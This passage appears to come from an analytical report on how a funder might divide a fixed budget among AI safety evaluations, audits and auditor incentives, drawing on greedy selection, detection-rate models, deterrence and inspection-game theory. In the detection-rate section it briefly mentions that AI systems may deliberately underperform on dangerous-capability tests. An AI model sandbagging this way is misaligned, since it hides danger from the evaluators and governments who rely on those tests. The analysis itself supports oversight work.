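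*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) measured this overlap in ordinary capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In one table of scores for 118 models on 114 benchmarks, eight underlying dimensions explained 90% of the variation. A model that does well on one chemistry exam usually does well on the next, so paying for the second exam adds little information.

The greedy rule accounts for overlap by choosing tasks one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most to those already chosen. It doesn't always find the best set. Suppose a developer has ten faults. Test Q finds five of them, R finds the other five, and P finds three of Q's and three of R's. If the funder can afford two tests, the greedy rule selects P first, because it finds six faults, and then Q or R, which adds only two more. That pair finds eight faults, while Q and R together would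 find all ten.

There is a limit to how badly the rule can do if three conditions hold:

- adding a task never lowers the total value
- a task adds no more to a large set than it would to a smaller set within it (mathematicians call this submodularity)
- all tasks cost the same

The greedy rule then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. Suppose the funder can afford *k* tasks. Adding the whole best set to the tasks already chosen would close the remaining gap to the best value. Because overlap can only reduce what a task adds, at least one task in that set must close at least 1/*k* of the gap, and the greedy rule picks a task at least that good. After *k* choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best value, which is less than 1/e.

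Submodularity fails when tests are worth more together than separately. For example, it might mean little if a model can plan a long project or if it knows the relevant chemistry, but a model that passes tests of both is worrying. The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) for such cases, where γ measures how close the problem is to submodular. When γ is one half, the guarantee drops to 39%.

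Unequal costs cause a worse problem. Ranking tasks by added value per pound, the natural way to account for cost, can leave the funder with only a small fraction of the value available. Suppose the budget is £10m, a £0.1m test averts 1 unit of harm, and a £10m audit averts 50. A funder following this rule buys the test first because it averts more harm per pound, then can't afford the audit, and so averts 1 unit instead of 50.

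Choosing the better of the greedy result and the best single task prevents this failure. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*≈0.42944* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) shows that this combined rule always achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible value, and that it has no higher guarantee. A funder who stops at the first task that doesn't fit the remaining budget, instead of skipping it and looking for a cheaper one, is guaranteed only about 36%.

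Ranking by value per pound can do very badly only if a single task costs about 44% of the budget or more. An AAL-2 audit at $1m would take about 8% of the £10m. If no task cost more than that audit, the ranking would guarantee 60% of the best achievable value without any extra check. Most funders should worry about tasks taking up a large share of the budget only when they consider something like an AAL-3 audit.

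Ranking by cost made a large difference in Smola's data, where a subject's cost was its number of questions. The task was to predict a model's scores across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using 1% of the questions. A greedy rule that accounted for subject size explained 84% of the variation in the remaining scores. Random choice explained 71%, and a greedy rule that ignored size explained 37%. When the budget was five subjects of any size, the greedy rule explained 92% and random choice 89%, a small gap like the one in the £10m example.

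On a sparser table, with two-thirds of the scores missing, no method reliably beat random choice, because there was too little data to show which tests overlapped. Safety evaluation data probably looks more like that sparse table, since outsiders have run few of the most sensitive tests on many models.

Predicting scores is also a different goal from averting harm. A method that selects tests for how well they predict other tests' scores tends to leave out a test unlike the others, even though that test might be the only one that covers a serious danger. A safety funder would have to weight each test by the harm it could reveal.

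The greedy rule can also help decide which benchmarks to drop. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), it identifies both benchmarks that add almost nothing and patterns in the scores that the chosen benchmarks miss. But it can find gaps only in what somebody already measures. When Smola left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group's scores no better than randomly chosen ones did.

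*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers an audit-allocation rule with the same 63% guarantee, for organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. Such a guarantee applies to the value that the funder calculates, so if the underlying estimates are wrong, an allocation that achieves 63% of the best calculated value could still improve safety very little.

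### Testing ahead of rising capability

A funder also has to divide the money for capability evaluation between tests for mild dangers and tests for severe ones. Tests for severe dangers are useless until a model is capable enough to pass them, but by then it may be too late to start building them.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem by putting all dangerous abilities on a single scale. Each AI model has a true level of danger that nobody can observe. Evaluators run tests at various levels, and their estimate is the highest level at which any test detects a dangerous ability. The paper assumes there are no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

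Each level *y* has a test sensitivity *r*(*y*), which is higher when evaluators have more or better tests there. Suppose that a government has set a danger threshold and a model has passed it. The chance that evaluators fail to notice is

exp(−*S*),

where *S* is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. If sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance of missing the crossing falls exponentially as the model moves further past the threshold. The estimate of danger also ends up about 1/*k* below the truth, so doubling sensitivity halves the error.

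Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and models gaining one level per period. These numbers are invented too. With strong tests at every level, evaluators notice the crossing after half a period on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they take 1.5 periods, and there is a just under 10% chance that they never notice.

In the next case, nobody has paid for good tests above level 6. The strong set still misses the crossing only about 10% of the time, because it covers levels 5 to 6 well, while the weak set misses it 40% of the time. If the threshold is above the point where good testing stops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

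The formula implies that tests below the threshold do not help detect the crossing, and that tests just above it start to help soonest. A funder who cared only about detecting the crossing would therefore spend the whole budget on tests just above the threshold. Bova and colleagues warn against this because evaluators would not see the danger rising, so governments would have less time to prepare. The threshold might also be too high, in which case harm would occur before any warning.

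If a funder tests only near the current estimate of danger and that estimate is too low, the funder will aim next year's tests too low as well, and the error will grow. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers, but they don't give a ratio.

Their case for spreading money rests on having two goals and not knowing how fast danger will rise, which is a different reason from the one in the £10m example. They assume that a given amount of work adds about the same sensitivity at any level, with no diminishing returns within a level. In practice, harder tests may well cost more, as the hardest tasks did in *AutoformBench*, and a funder would then need to spend more at the highest levels to get the same coverage.

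Bova and colleagues also describe how tests can fall behind capability. If competition leads companies to cut spending on new tests, their existing tests keep the estimate accurate for a while. Then models become too capable for those tests, and the error jumps with little warning. This seems to me a good argument for spending public money on tests at the top of the capability scale. But if all goes well, tests built early will find nothing for years, and a budget reviewer could easily mistake that for waste.

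The model is hard to use for setting an actual budget. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test advanced AI models, and concluded that they couldn't take the sensitivities directly from the results. They also acknowledge that AI systems may deliberately underperform, which would lower sensitivity where the danger is greatest.

Ruling out false alarms matters too, because the estimate depends on the single most alarming result. If 20 independent tests each have a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. More testing would then make the estimate less reliable unless the funder also paid to check the alarming results.

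### Guessed weights

Nobody knows that 60 units of harm are at stake at A. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes a searcher's believed chance of success from the true chance. A plan based on a mistaken belief about where to look maximises only the believed chance.

Moderate mistakes about the weights do little damage in the example. If the true weights are 45, 45 and 10, a funder who chooses the best split for 60, 30 and 10 loses only 0.6 units. But if the funder has swapped the weights of A and C, so that the true weights are 10, 30 and 60, the same split loses 20.6 units.

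One response is to choose the allocation with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the additional harm that a better-informed funder would have averted. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this approach to choose a fixed rule for dividing an AI company's computing power. In the example, suppose that the funder can't tell whether A or C is the developer with 60 units at stake. Minimising worst-case regret then gives about £3.4m each to A and C and £3.1m to B, with a regret of 4.0 units in either case. An equal split does almost as well. Equal shares are therefore a sensible choice for a funder who has no idea which developer is most dangerous, but a funder who does could avert considerably more harm with an unequal split.

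The weights often come from evaluations. Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that evaluations direct scarce money towards the threats where it does the most good, so a test that exaggerates one threat takes resources from the others.

Chance can have the same effect. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which studies how to divide a sample among groups, warns that always sampling where the estimated gain is largest can put too much of the sample into groups whose early results happened to look extreme. Its method draws from the range of plausible values instead of relying on a single estimate, so groups with uncertain estimates continue to be sampled. Neglected areas need that protection because, as *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) points out about adaptive testing, a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than proven safe.

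A funder can revise the weights as news arrives, though how often to do so is a separate problem.

### Minimum spends and shared tools

Some work achieves nothing below a certain size. An uplift study with three participants is nearly worthless, and a team needs time to learn a developer's systems before it can find anything subtle. Suppose the first £5m spent at A finds nothing and the usual curve starts only after that. The previous best split then averts only 30.1 units, because it gives A £4.99m, just under the threshold. The new best split gives A £8.2m, B £1.8m and C nothing, and averts 65.7 units.

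A funder who moves money in small steps would never find that split. If A starts with nothing, its first £100,000 does no good, so the funder gives all the money to B and C, which averts 37.2 units. This allocation is far from the best split but still passes the test for it, because marginal values are equal at B and C and A's first pound is worth less. The test is reliable only when returns diminish.

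The remedy is to compare whole plans, including one that funds A to at least the minimum and one that leaves A out. In the example, A is worth funding if the minimum is below about £8.1m. Real funders will rarely know the minimum, so after £4m of work that finds nothing, they can't tell whether A is safe or the work needed another £1m.

Shared tools, such as a biology test that works on every company's models, can increase what the budget achieves. The value of such a test is the sum of its benefits at each developer. Suppose that it costs £2m to build and does as much good at each of A, B and C as £1m of separate spending there. Buying the test and dividing the remaining £8m well would achieve as much as an £11m budget without it, and avert 87.4 units instead of 85.15. If the test did not work on C's models, this advantage would disappear.

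With three developers, a shared tool is worth buying if each pound spent on it does more than a third as much good at each developer as a pound spent on that developer alone. A funder who charged the whole cost to one developer's budget would wrongly reject many such tools. The European tender avoids this by having a separate lot for tools.

A flaw in a shared tool affects every evaluation that uses it. If the biology test misses a certain kind of dangerous ability, it will miss that ability at all three developers, and their reassuring results will look like independent evidence when they are not. A funder could keep some of the savings for a second test by a different team.

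## Models in which developers react to the chance of an audit

An audit can prevent harm without finding anything, because a developer that expects one may decide not to break the rules. Models that include this reaction can lead to very different allocations from the search models, and in some of them the funder does best by treating identical developers unequally.

### The deterrence threshold

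Suppose that a developer gains *G* by breaking a rule, for example by skipping a safety measure to release a model sooner, and pays a penalty *F* if auditors catch it. If it cares only about money, it complies when

*q* × *F* ≥ *G*,

where *q* is the probability of detection. The deterrence threshold is the lowest probability of audit at which breaking the rule no longer pays. If audits are fully reliable, it equals *G*/*F*.

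Suppose developers A, B and C each gain £20m by breaking the rule and face a penalty of £50m, so the threshold is an audit probability of 0.4. The funder can afford one fully reliable audit a year and chooses the developer by lottery. With equal chances of one third, each developer expects to pay £16.7m in penalties, which is less than the gain, so all three break the rule. With chances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, A and B comply and only C breaks it. At exactly 0.4 a developer is indifferent, so a careful funder would go slightly higher. If all the harm comes from rule-breaking, the unequal lottery deters the two developers that account for 90 of the 100 units at stake.

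Deterring all three developers would take 1.2 audits a year, while 0.8 is enough to deter two. Paying for more than 0.8 therefore deters nobody else until the budget covers 1.2, so equalising marginal value is as unreliable a guide here as it was for work with a minimum spend.

The threshold depends heavily on what happens to a developer that is caught. The example assumes that the developer keeps its £20m. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a model of audits that check whether AI companies have removed people's data from trained models, assumes instead that the company pays a fine and must also carry out the removal it avoided, which worsens its model's performance. If A, B and C had to give up the gain as well as pay the penalty, the threshold would fall to 20/70, or 0.29, and giving each an equal chance of an audit would deter all three. A legal power to reverse the gain would then deter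 them as effectively as a 20% larger audit budget.

Lost reputation has a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the condition for compliance as *k* < ρ(*F* + *L*), where *k* is the cost of complying, ρ is the probability of detection, *F* is the penalty and *L* is any further loss. If bad publicity cost each developer another £10m, the threshold for ρ would be one third, and giving each developer an equal chance of being audited would be just enough to secure compliance.

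Unreliable audits raise the threshold. In an example from the same work, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 8/20 × 0.8, or 0.32. A developer with one deficient control, a £20m gain and a £50m penalty would not be deterred even if it were certain to be audited, because its expected penalty would be only £16m. Three annual audits would catch the deficiency with probability 0.686, which would be enough to deter the developer if it had to leave the deficiency in place for all three years to collect its £20m. That probability assumes the audits are independent, but auditors who use the same method every year may repeatedly miss the same deficiency.

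*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that funders should improve detection within an audit or choose the controls better, rather than hire more auditors. The example only partly supports this. Perfect detection would raise the chance of detection from 0.32 to 0.40, while inspecting all 20 controls at the existing 80% detection rate would raise it to 0.80. The case for better detection depends on the paper's claim that automated checks cost almost nothing to add. That may be true of paperwork controls, but it is much less plausible for expert red-teaming.

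### Is it fair to audit some developers more?

Under the unequal lottery, four out of five audits go to A and B, which are complying, while C breaks the rule and still comes out £10m ahead on average. A and B each forgo £20m, and together they bear most of the disruption. They could reasonably complain that the funder is helping a competitor that cheats.

The funder can best defend choosing A and B by pointing to the greater harm at stake there, a criterion it can publish and apply to anyone. It could also rotate the developers so that each has the lowest chance of audit one year in three. If it announced the rotation, two developers would still comply every year, but they would not always be the two with the most harm at stake. Average averted harm would fall from 92 units a year to about 73, counting the violations that audits find as averted harm. Keeping the rotation secret would be much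 worse, because each developer would then estimate its chance of audit at one third, and all three would break the rule.

Equal auditing is the better policy if the funder wants to minimise the largest amount that any developer can gain by cheating. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* considers an auditor with this aim and finds that, if the payments and penalties are the same for every successful claim, the best policy audits all those claims at the same rate. In the example, cheating leaves each developer £3.3m better off under equal auditing, but leaves C £10m better off under the unequal lottery. If developers resist small temptations but give in to large ones, because their staff would object or their managers have some conscience, equal auditing could deter all three.

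Uncertainty about the penalty is a weaker reason to audit equally. Equal chances would work if the true cost of being caught were £60m or more, but the funder would have to be about 88% sure of this before equal chances averted more expected harm than the unequal lottery. If the true cost might instead be lower than £50m, the funder could use chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which would deter A and B at any cost above £40m. But C would then know that it had no chance of being audited.

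### Announcements that developers believe

Deterrence requires developers to believe the announced chances of an audit. Once A and B comply, auditing them finds nothing, so the funder will be tempted to send the auditors elsewhere, and A and B may expect this.

Theorists call the version without binding promises an inspection game. In equilibrium, the auditor audits just often enough that developers gain nothing by breaking the rule, and developers break it just often enough that an audit is worth what it costs. In an example where an audit costs £0.4m, the auditor values catching a violation at £2m and the penalty is £50m, developers break the rule 20% of the time and face an audit 40% of the time. Doubling the penalty to £100m halves the audit rate to 20%, but developers still break the rule 20% of the time.

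*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in its own model of an AI system and the auditor that checks it. It also cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishments did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. The paradox disappears if the auditor can commit to an audit policy in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that a higher penalty then never leaves the auditor worse off, because the auditor can audit less often and still deter the same people. A funder could commit, for example, by holding a public lottery with published odds.

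### When cheating spreads the audits too thinly

In the lottery, A's chance of an audit doesn't depend on what B and C do. If auditors instead see everyone's claims before choosing which to check, A's chance does depend on B and C, because a fixed number of audits covers a smaller share of the false claims when there are more of them.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* studies this problem for a large population of people claiming benefits or loans. Each person has a true type that only they know, and higher types receive larger payments. An agency announces how it will respond to any pattern of claims, subject to a limit on the expected number of audits. The penalty for a false claim is at least as large as the payment. If the policy allows several stable outcomes, the paper assumes the claimants end up in the one worst for the agency.

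Take 100 claimants, of whom 50 are entitled to £1,000, 30 to £2,000 and 20 to £3,000, with a £5,000 penalty for a false claim. (These numbers are invented to fit the model.) If everyone claims £3,000, 20 audits give each claimant a 20% chance of being checked. Someone entitled to £2,000 gains £1,000 by lying and expects to lose £1,000, so lying costs nothing on average, and people entitled to less gain more from it. With 20 audits or fewer, everyone claiming the top payment is therefore a stable outcome whatever the agency does. In general, this critical budget is

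*n* × (top payment − next payment) / (penalty for a false top claim),

where *n* is the number of claimants. At or below it, the best the agency can do is spend every audit on claims for the top payment.

Keeping developers honest takes fewer audits than restoring honesty once they all lie. If everyone is honest, the agency needs to check just over 40% of the 20 top claims and 20% of the 30 middle claims, or about 14 audits in total. An agency that can afford 15 audits might therefore see either honest claims or universal lying. An agency that can afford 21 can rule out universal lying, and would then carry out only about 14. Being able to carry out the other seven still deters lying, although a budget reviewer might well want to cut them.

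Above the critical budget, the agency can compute the best audit policy quite easily. The paper proves that it needs to consider only patterns in which everyone below some cutoff makes the same false claim and everyone else is honest. For each pattern, the agency makes every false claim at or above the cutoff equally attractive, because liars would otherwise switch to the most attractive one. To make a false claim worth *u*, the agency checks claims for a payment *P* with probability (*P* − *u*)/*F*. Setting *u* to £1,000 gives the 40% and 20% probabilities above. The agency finds the best value of *u* within its budget for each pattern, then picks the pattern with the best result. The number of patterns grows only with the square of the number of types. Sometimes the best policy tolerates some lying, as the lottery does with C.

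The policy's method of enforcing its chosen pattern is less practical. If the claims don't match the pattern, the agency either audits only the top claims or audits nobody, depending on the case. Auditing nobody makes the unwanted pattern unstable, because people would then rush to claim the top payment. The mathematics is sound, but a public body seems unlikely to announce such a policy.

Something similar could happen if AI developers claimed that their models were low-risk to avoid a safety requirement. Suppose there are three developers, and the funder can audit only one, chosen at random from those that make the claim. A false claim again gains a developer £20m and carries a £50m penalty if an audit exposes it. If all three make false claims, each faces a one-third chance of an audit, so lying is profitable on average. If only two do, each faces a one-half chance, and lying loses money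 on average.

The funder could improve on this by announcing that it will audit A's claim if A makes one, otherwise B's, and otherwise C's. A would know that any claim it made would be audited, so it would not lie. B could work that out and would expect its own claim to be audited, and so would C. One audit would therefore deter all three. However, this fails if A's model really is low-risk, because A's honest claim would use up the audit and B and C could lie safely.

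With only three developers, each one's choice noticeably changes the risk for the others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* rules this out by assuming a population so large that no individual's choice affects the others. It leaves small groups and unreliable audits to future work, though both are normal in AI.

### Moving problems to where auditors look least

Developers can also react by changing which faults they repair. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* models a developer that sees how auditors will divide their attention among categories of harm before it divides its own repair work. The auditors see only statistics with random noise added to protect the people in the data, so they have to divide limited accuracy, as well as follow-up work, among the categories. The developer weighs the cost of repairs against its exposure, which is the remaining harm in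 each category multiplied by how well auditors can observe it, so it does less repair work in the categories auditors observe less well.

A simplified example without noise shows how following up in proportion to harm can backfire. Suppose 40 of A's 60 units of harm come from cyberattack and 20 from manipulation. A has two units of repair effort, and each unit removes 63% of the harm remaining in the category to which A applies it. The penalty is proportional to the harm auditors find.

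If auditors give two-thirds of their follow-up to cyber, A puts 1.69 units of effort into cyber and 0.31 into manipulation, which leaves 22.1 units of harm. If they split follow-up equally, A puts 1.35 into cyber and 0.65 into manipulation, which leaves 20.8, the lowest possible total. The two-thirds split is proportional to harm, and it counts the harm twice because the larger penalty for cyber faults already gives A more reason to repair them. If every fault carried the same penalty, proportional follow-up would give the best result. A funder therefore needs to know how penalties are set before choosing a follow-up rule.

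The paper's own counterexample to harm-proportional allocation concerns accuracy rather than follow-up. Two categories are equally harmful, so the proportional rule splits accuracy equally between them, but the same allowance of accuracy reveals more about one than the other. Moving some accuracy to the category that auditors see less well improves on the equal split. This proves that the proportional rule can fail, but the same change would help even if the developer didn't react, because extra accuracy is worth less where the statistics are already informative.

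The paper's evidence about the reaction itself comes from a separate theorem, which assumes two otherwise identical categories and a developer that spends its whole repair budget. If auditors see one category less well, and society cares at least as much about that category, the developer's reaction leaves more weighted harm than an equal division of repairs would. The remaining harm is weighted by its importance and by how poorly auditors can see it.

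Uneven attention can also be the right choice. In one of the paper's examples, three harms are equally large, but society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. Concentrating on the first reduces the weighted harm from 4.19 to 3.97. The unweighted total rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, because the developer neglects the other two, so the policy is an improvement only if the weights are right.

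The paper also proposes an algorithm that predicts the developer's response to an allocation and adjusts the allocation step by step. In simulations with unequal weights, it did 13–20% better than allocating in proportion to those weights. But the simulated developers behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed, and nobody has tested whether real developers do.

A funder could try to prevent such shifts by keeping its plans secret, as AISI does with its test methods, but deterrence works only if developers know they are likely to be examined. A sensible compromise is to publish each developer's overall chance of an audit and keep secret which faults the auditors will look for.

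### Paying auditors for what they catch

The models so far assume that auditors do their best. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, ask how a government should pay private auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones. In their model, auditors choose whether to invest in high-quality methods. AI companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Both groups tend to copy their most successful peers.

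In the main version, high-quality auditors catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, low-quality auditors never do, and high quality costs an auditor 1 unit of profit. The government can pay 1.2 units for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Alternatively, it can pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back if it learns that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The payoff formulas in the paper give these profits:

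| Companies' behaviour | Pay per catch: high quality | Pay per catch: low quality | Pay unless missed: high quality | Pay unless missed: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch never makes high-quality auditing worthwhile for them at this price. A bigger reward could, but only while companies were always unsafe. Companies would learn to behave safely under good auditors, who would then have nobody to catch. Auditors would stop investing in quality, and companies would become unsafe again.

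When auditors are paid unless they miss something, high quality is their better choice only if companies behave safely because of the auditor, which is exactly when good auditing helps. If companies become safe regardless, auditors earn more by cutting quality, and unsafe behaviour can return. Mixing this scheme with payments per catch is also risky. The auditing system broke down when payments per catch made up a fifth of the incentive, although a tenth did little damage.

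The reward has to exceed the profit that an auditor gives up by investing in quality, which is 1 unit here. It has to be larger if low-quality auditors sometimes catch unsafe companies by luck. Bova et al. warn against making it much larger, because auditors would then invest even where they couldn't deter anyone, and would slow down companies that society would rather leave alone. They call this over-regulation. They also find that, for similar reasons, a detection rate of about 60% works better in their main model than a higher one.

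That advice depends on what counts as social benefit. The main version counts only the AI companies' payoffs and leaves out harm to outsiders. When Bova et al. include such harm, set at 20% of the social benefit of getting new AI early, over-regulation is no longer a major concern and larger rewards become justifiable. Public funders exist largely to prevent harm to outsiders, so they should worry much less about over-regulation than the main version suggests.

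Taking the money back also requires the government to discover what auditors missed. If it discovered only a quarter of the misses, a low-quality auditor would keep the payment three times out of four, so the reward would have to be more than four times the profit gap instead of just above it. A funder with a fixed budget should therefore set aside some of it to repeat a sample of audits. Waiting for accidents to reveal the misses would be a poor substitute, since audits are meant to prevent accidents.

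Bova et al. do not object to ordinary bug bounties, where a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its own systems and faces no punishment for what they find. A problem arises if a regulator penalises companies based on those findings. It can also arise without any cash reward, for example if auditors win future contracts through a reputation for catching companies.

The case against paying auditors for the violations they detect is strongest when companies can judge an auditor's quality in advance. Companies that can't do this cannot limit their violations to times when they expect a weak auditor, so good auditors will still find violations. Experiments in other industries give some direct evidence on how auditors respond to pay.

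### How well the models fit AI developers

Most of these models need more companies than the most advanced part of the AI industry has. When Bova et al. reduced the number of AI companies in their model from 50 to 10, behaviour became more erratic and payments to auditors reduced risk less.

Weak penalties are a more serious problem. If the penalty in the example were £15m, the threshold would be 1.33, so even a certain audit would not deter anyone. The American centre relies on voluntary access, so a developer can refuse to be tested. Bova et al. also doubt that governments could keep a powerful AI company out of the market, and in the main version of their model, the penalty merely slows down companies that auditors catch. A funder in a country with weak penalties should choose audits mainly for what they are likely to find.

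Reputation may fill part of the gap. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), journalists and commentators can investigate developers, acting as an informal regulator. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide whether to keep using and checking an AI system based on its past performance. In that model, weak enforcement still allows unsafe development to persist or even dominate. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) considers a case in which users know the regulator's reputation and trust AI systems accordingly. All these mechanisms depend on information, so an unpublished audit adds little to the penalty for being caught. If the harm falls on people who aren't customers, users may not punish the developer even when they know about it.

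Developers also don't know about some of their models' faults, and no penalty can make a company avoid a danger it is unaware of. A penalty might encourage the company to search harder for faults, or to avoid searching if the law punishes only those it knew about. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* assumes that the developer knows all the harms it causes, which is doubtful for AI models because their abilities often surprise the people who built them.

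The table shows how much this matters with one audit a year, assuming that an audit finds every fault in time to prevent the harm and that deliberate rule-breaking accounts for the same share of harm at each developer.

| Chance of audit (A, B, C) | Harm averted if all of it is deliberate | If half is deliberate | If none is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 92 | 65 | 38 |
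| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 90 | 69 | 48 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Equal audit chances do worst in every column. The lottery that deters best does badly if developers don't know about their faults, because it sends auditors to A only 40% of the time. Chances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 are a good compromise because they still deter A and B and use the spare audit time at A, where unknown faults do the most harm.

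## Fixed targets and periodic repricing compared

A funder that has chosen an allocation still has to get evaluators to deliver it at prices within the budget. No published study appears to compare fixed targets with periodic repricing for AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues call for research on how to pay AI auditors. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reports on AI evaluations that covers how the auditors were paid and whether performance pay could have biased the results. If many reports included this information, researchers could eventually compare the two schemes. For now, the case for either scheme rests on general economic theory, much of it decades old, and on a few recent models of AI regulation.

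### The two schemes as procedures

A fixed-target scheme has three steps:

1. Choose a target quantity and a price for each kind of work, so that meeting every target costs exactly the budget.
2. Pay that price for each unit delivered, up to the target.
3. Change nothing until the period ends.

Periodic repricing starts in the same way but adds a review:

1. Choose targets and opening prices that add up to the budget.
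2. Ask evaluators how much of each kind of work they would do at the current price, and buy up to the target.
3. At each review, raise the price of work that evaluators offered too little of, and lower the price of work they offered too much of.
4. Multiply all the new prices by the same factor, so that meeting every target again costs exactly the budget.
5. Return to step 2.

A simple formula for step 3 is

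new price = old price × (1 + *s* × (target − offer)/target),

where *s* is how strongly the funder reacts. The formula uses offers because a funder with a fixed budget can't pay for unlimited extra deliveries.

Suppose £10m buys 40 evaluations at £100,000, 20 red-team exercises at £200,000 and 4 audits at £500,000. In the first year, evaluators offer 60 evaluations, 16 exercises and 4 audits, and *s* is one half.

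| Work | Target | Offer | Old price | Price after step 3 | Price after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 40 | 60 | £100,000 | £75,000 | £79,800 |
| Red-team exercise | 20 | 16 | £200,000 | £220,000 | £234,000 |
| Audit | 4 | 4 | £500,000 | £500,000 | £531,900 |

In the last column, the auditors' price rises by 6% even though they offered exactly what the funder wanted. This happens because cheaper evaluations left £0.6m unspent, and step 4 raises all prices to use it up. A funder with willing suppliers would do better to skip step 4 and buy more work with the £0.6m. Rescaling is more useful when the new prices would exceed the budget.

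The rule also takes the targets as given. The funder can use it to find the price at which evaluators will do 20 exercises, but not to decide whether 20 is the right number.

### When automation halves the cost of an evaluation

Suppose the opening prices match evaluators' costs, and then automation cuts the cost of an evaluation from £100,000 to £50,000. Under fixed targets, the funder goes on paying £4m for 40 evaluations that now cost £2m, and the evaluators keep the other £2m every year until the period ends. Under repricing, a funder that learned the new cost could cut the price to £50,000 and spend the £2m on ten more red-team exercises. (It would have to skip step 4, which would otherwise raise every price by 25% and buy nothing extra.)

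Ten more exercises may not be the best use of the £2m, which could instead buy 40 more evaluations at the new price, or four more audits. The funder should compare the marginal value of each option. Red-teamers would also need to find staff for 50% more work, which may be impossible within a year.

The larger difficulty is that evaluators can anticipate the price cut. Suppose the automation costs them £3m to build, the contract lasts three years, and the funder can observe their costs.

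| Funder's rule | Evaluators' saving over three years | Worth building for £3m? | Extra exercises over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fixed for three years | £6m | Yes | 0 |
| Price cut to cost after each year | £2m | No | 0 |
| Price cut by half the saving after year one | £4m | Yes | 10 |

Full repricing saves the funder nothing here, because the automation that would produce the saving is never built. Fixed prices get it built, but the funder benefits only when it signs the next contract. Within the three years, sharing the saving works better for the funder than either. This ranking depends on the automation costing £3m. If it cost nothing, for instance because a software company sold it cheaply to everyone, cutting the price to cost would free £2m in each of years two and three, enough for 20 more exercises.

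### The ratchet effect

The table assumes that the funder can see what an evaluation costs. If it can't, evaluators have a reason to build the automation and hide the saving. This is an example of the ratchet effect, in which people hold back performance now because doing well would bring harder targets or lower prices later.

The effect also occurs with targets. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) traces the idea to studies of Soviet planning, where a factory that met its target got a higher one the next year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a firm that weighs a larger reward today against more ambitious targets in future. A fixed-target scheme avoids the problem only while the targets stay fixed. If evaluators expect the next contract to reflect their results under this one, they will start to hold back as renewal approaches.

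Periodic repricing can remove most or all of the incentive to exceed a target. Suppose a funder pays a £1 bonus for each unit above target, and each year moves the target halfway towards what the evaluator actually delivered. An extra unit earns £1 this year, but it raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. If the evaluator discounts future money at 10% a year, those losses are worth 83p today, so the £1 bonus is really worth 17p. If the funder raises targets but never lowers them, the extra unit costs the evaluator 50p every year from then on. Those losses are worth £5 today, so delivering the unit leaves the evaluator £4 worse off even after the bonus.

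Laffont and Tirole (1988) study the case where a buyer can't commit to future terms and later sets them using what the supplier has revealed. A supplier with low costs then has reason to behave like one with high costs, which economists call pooling. In the automation case, pooling would mean that efficient evaluators offered exactly 40 evaluations at £100,000. The funder would see the target met and leave the price unchanged. Repricing would then produce the same result as fixed targets but cost more to administer.

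Bhaskar studies a setting where both sides are still learning how difficult a job is, such as when a firm installs new equipment. Without commitment, the problem can be so severe that no payment scheme sustains an intermediate level of effort. AI evaluation fits this setting fairly well, since neither the funder nor the evaluator can know what testing next year's models will involve.

Sharing the saving lets the funder keep evaluators honest with fewer inspections. Some inspections are still needed, because an evaluator keeps £2m a year by hiding the saving and only £1m by reporting it. Suppose that the funder inspects evaluators' accounts and recovers £4m from any evaluator that hid a year's saving. It has to inspect with a probability of at least one half if honest evaluators lose the whole £2m, but one quarter is enough if they lose only £1m.

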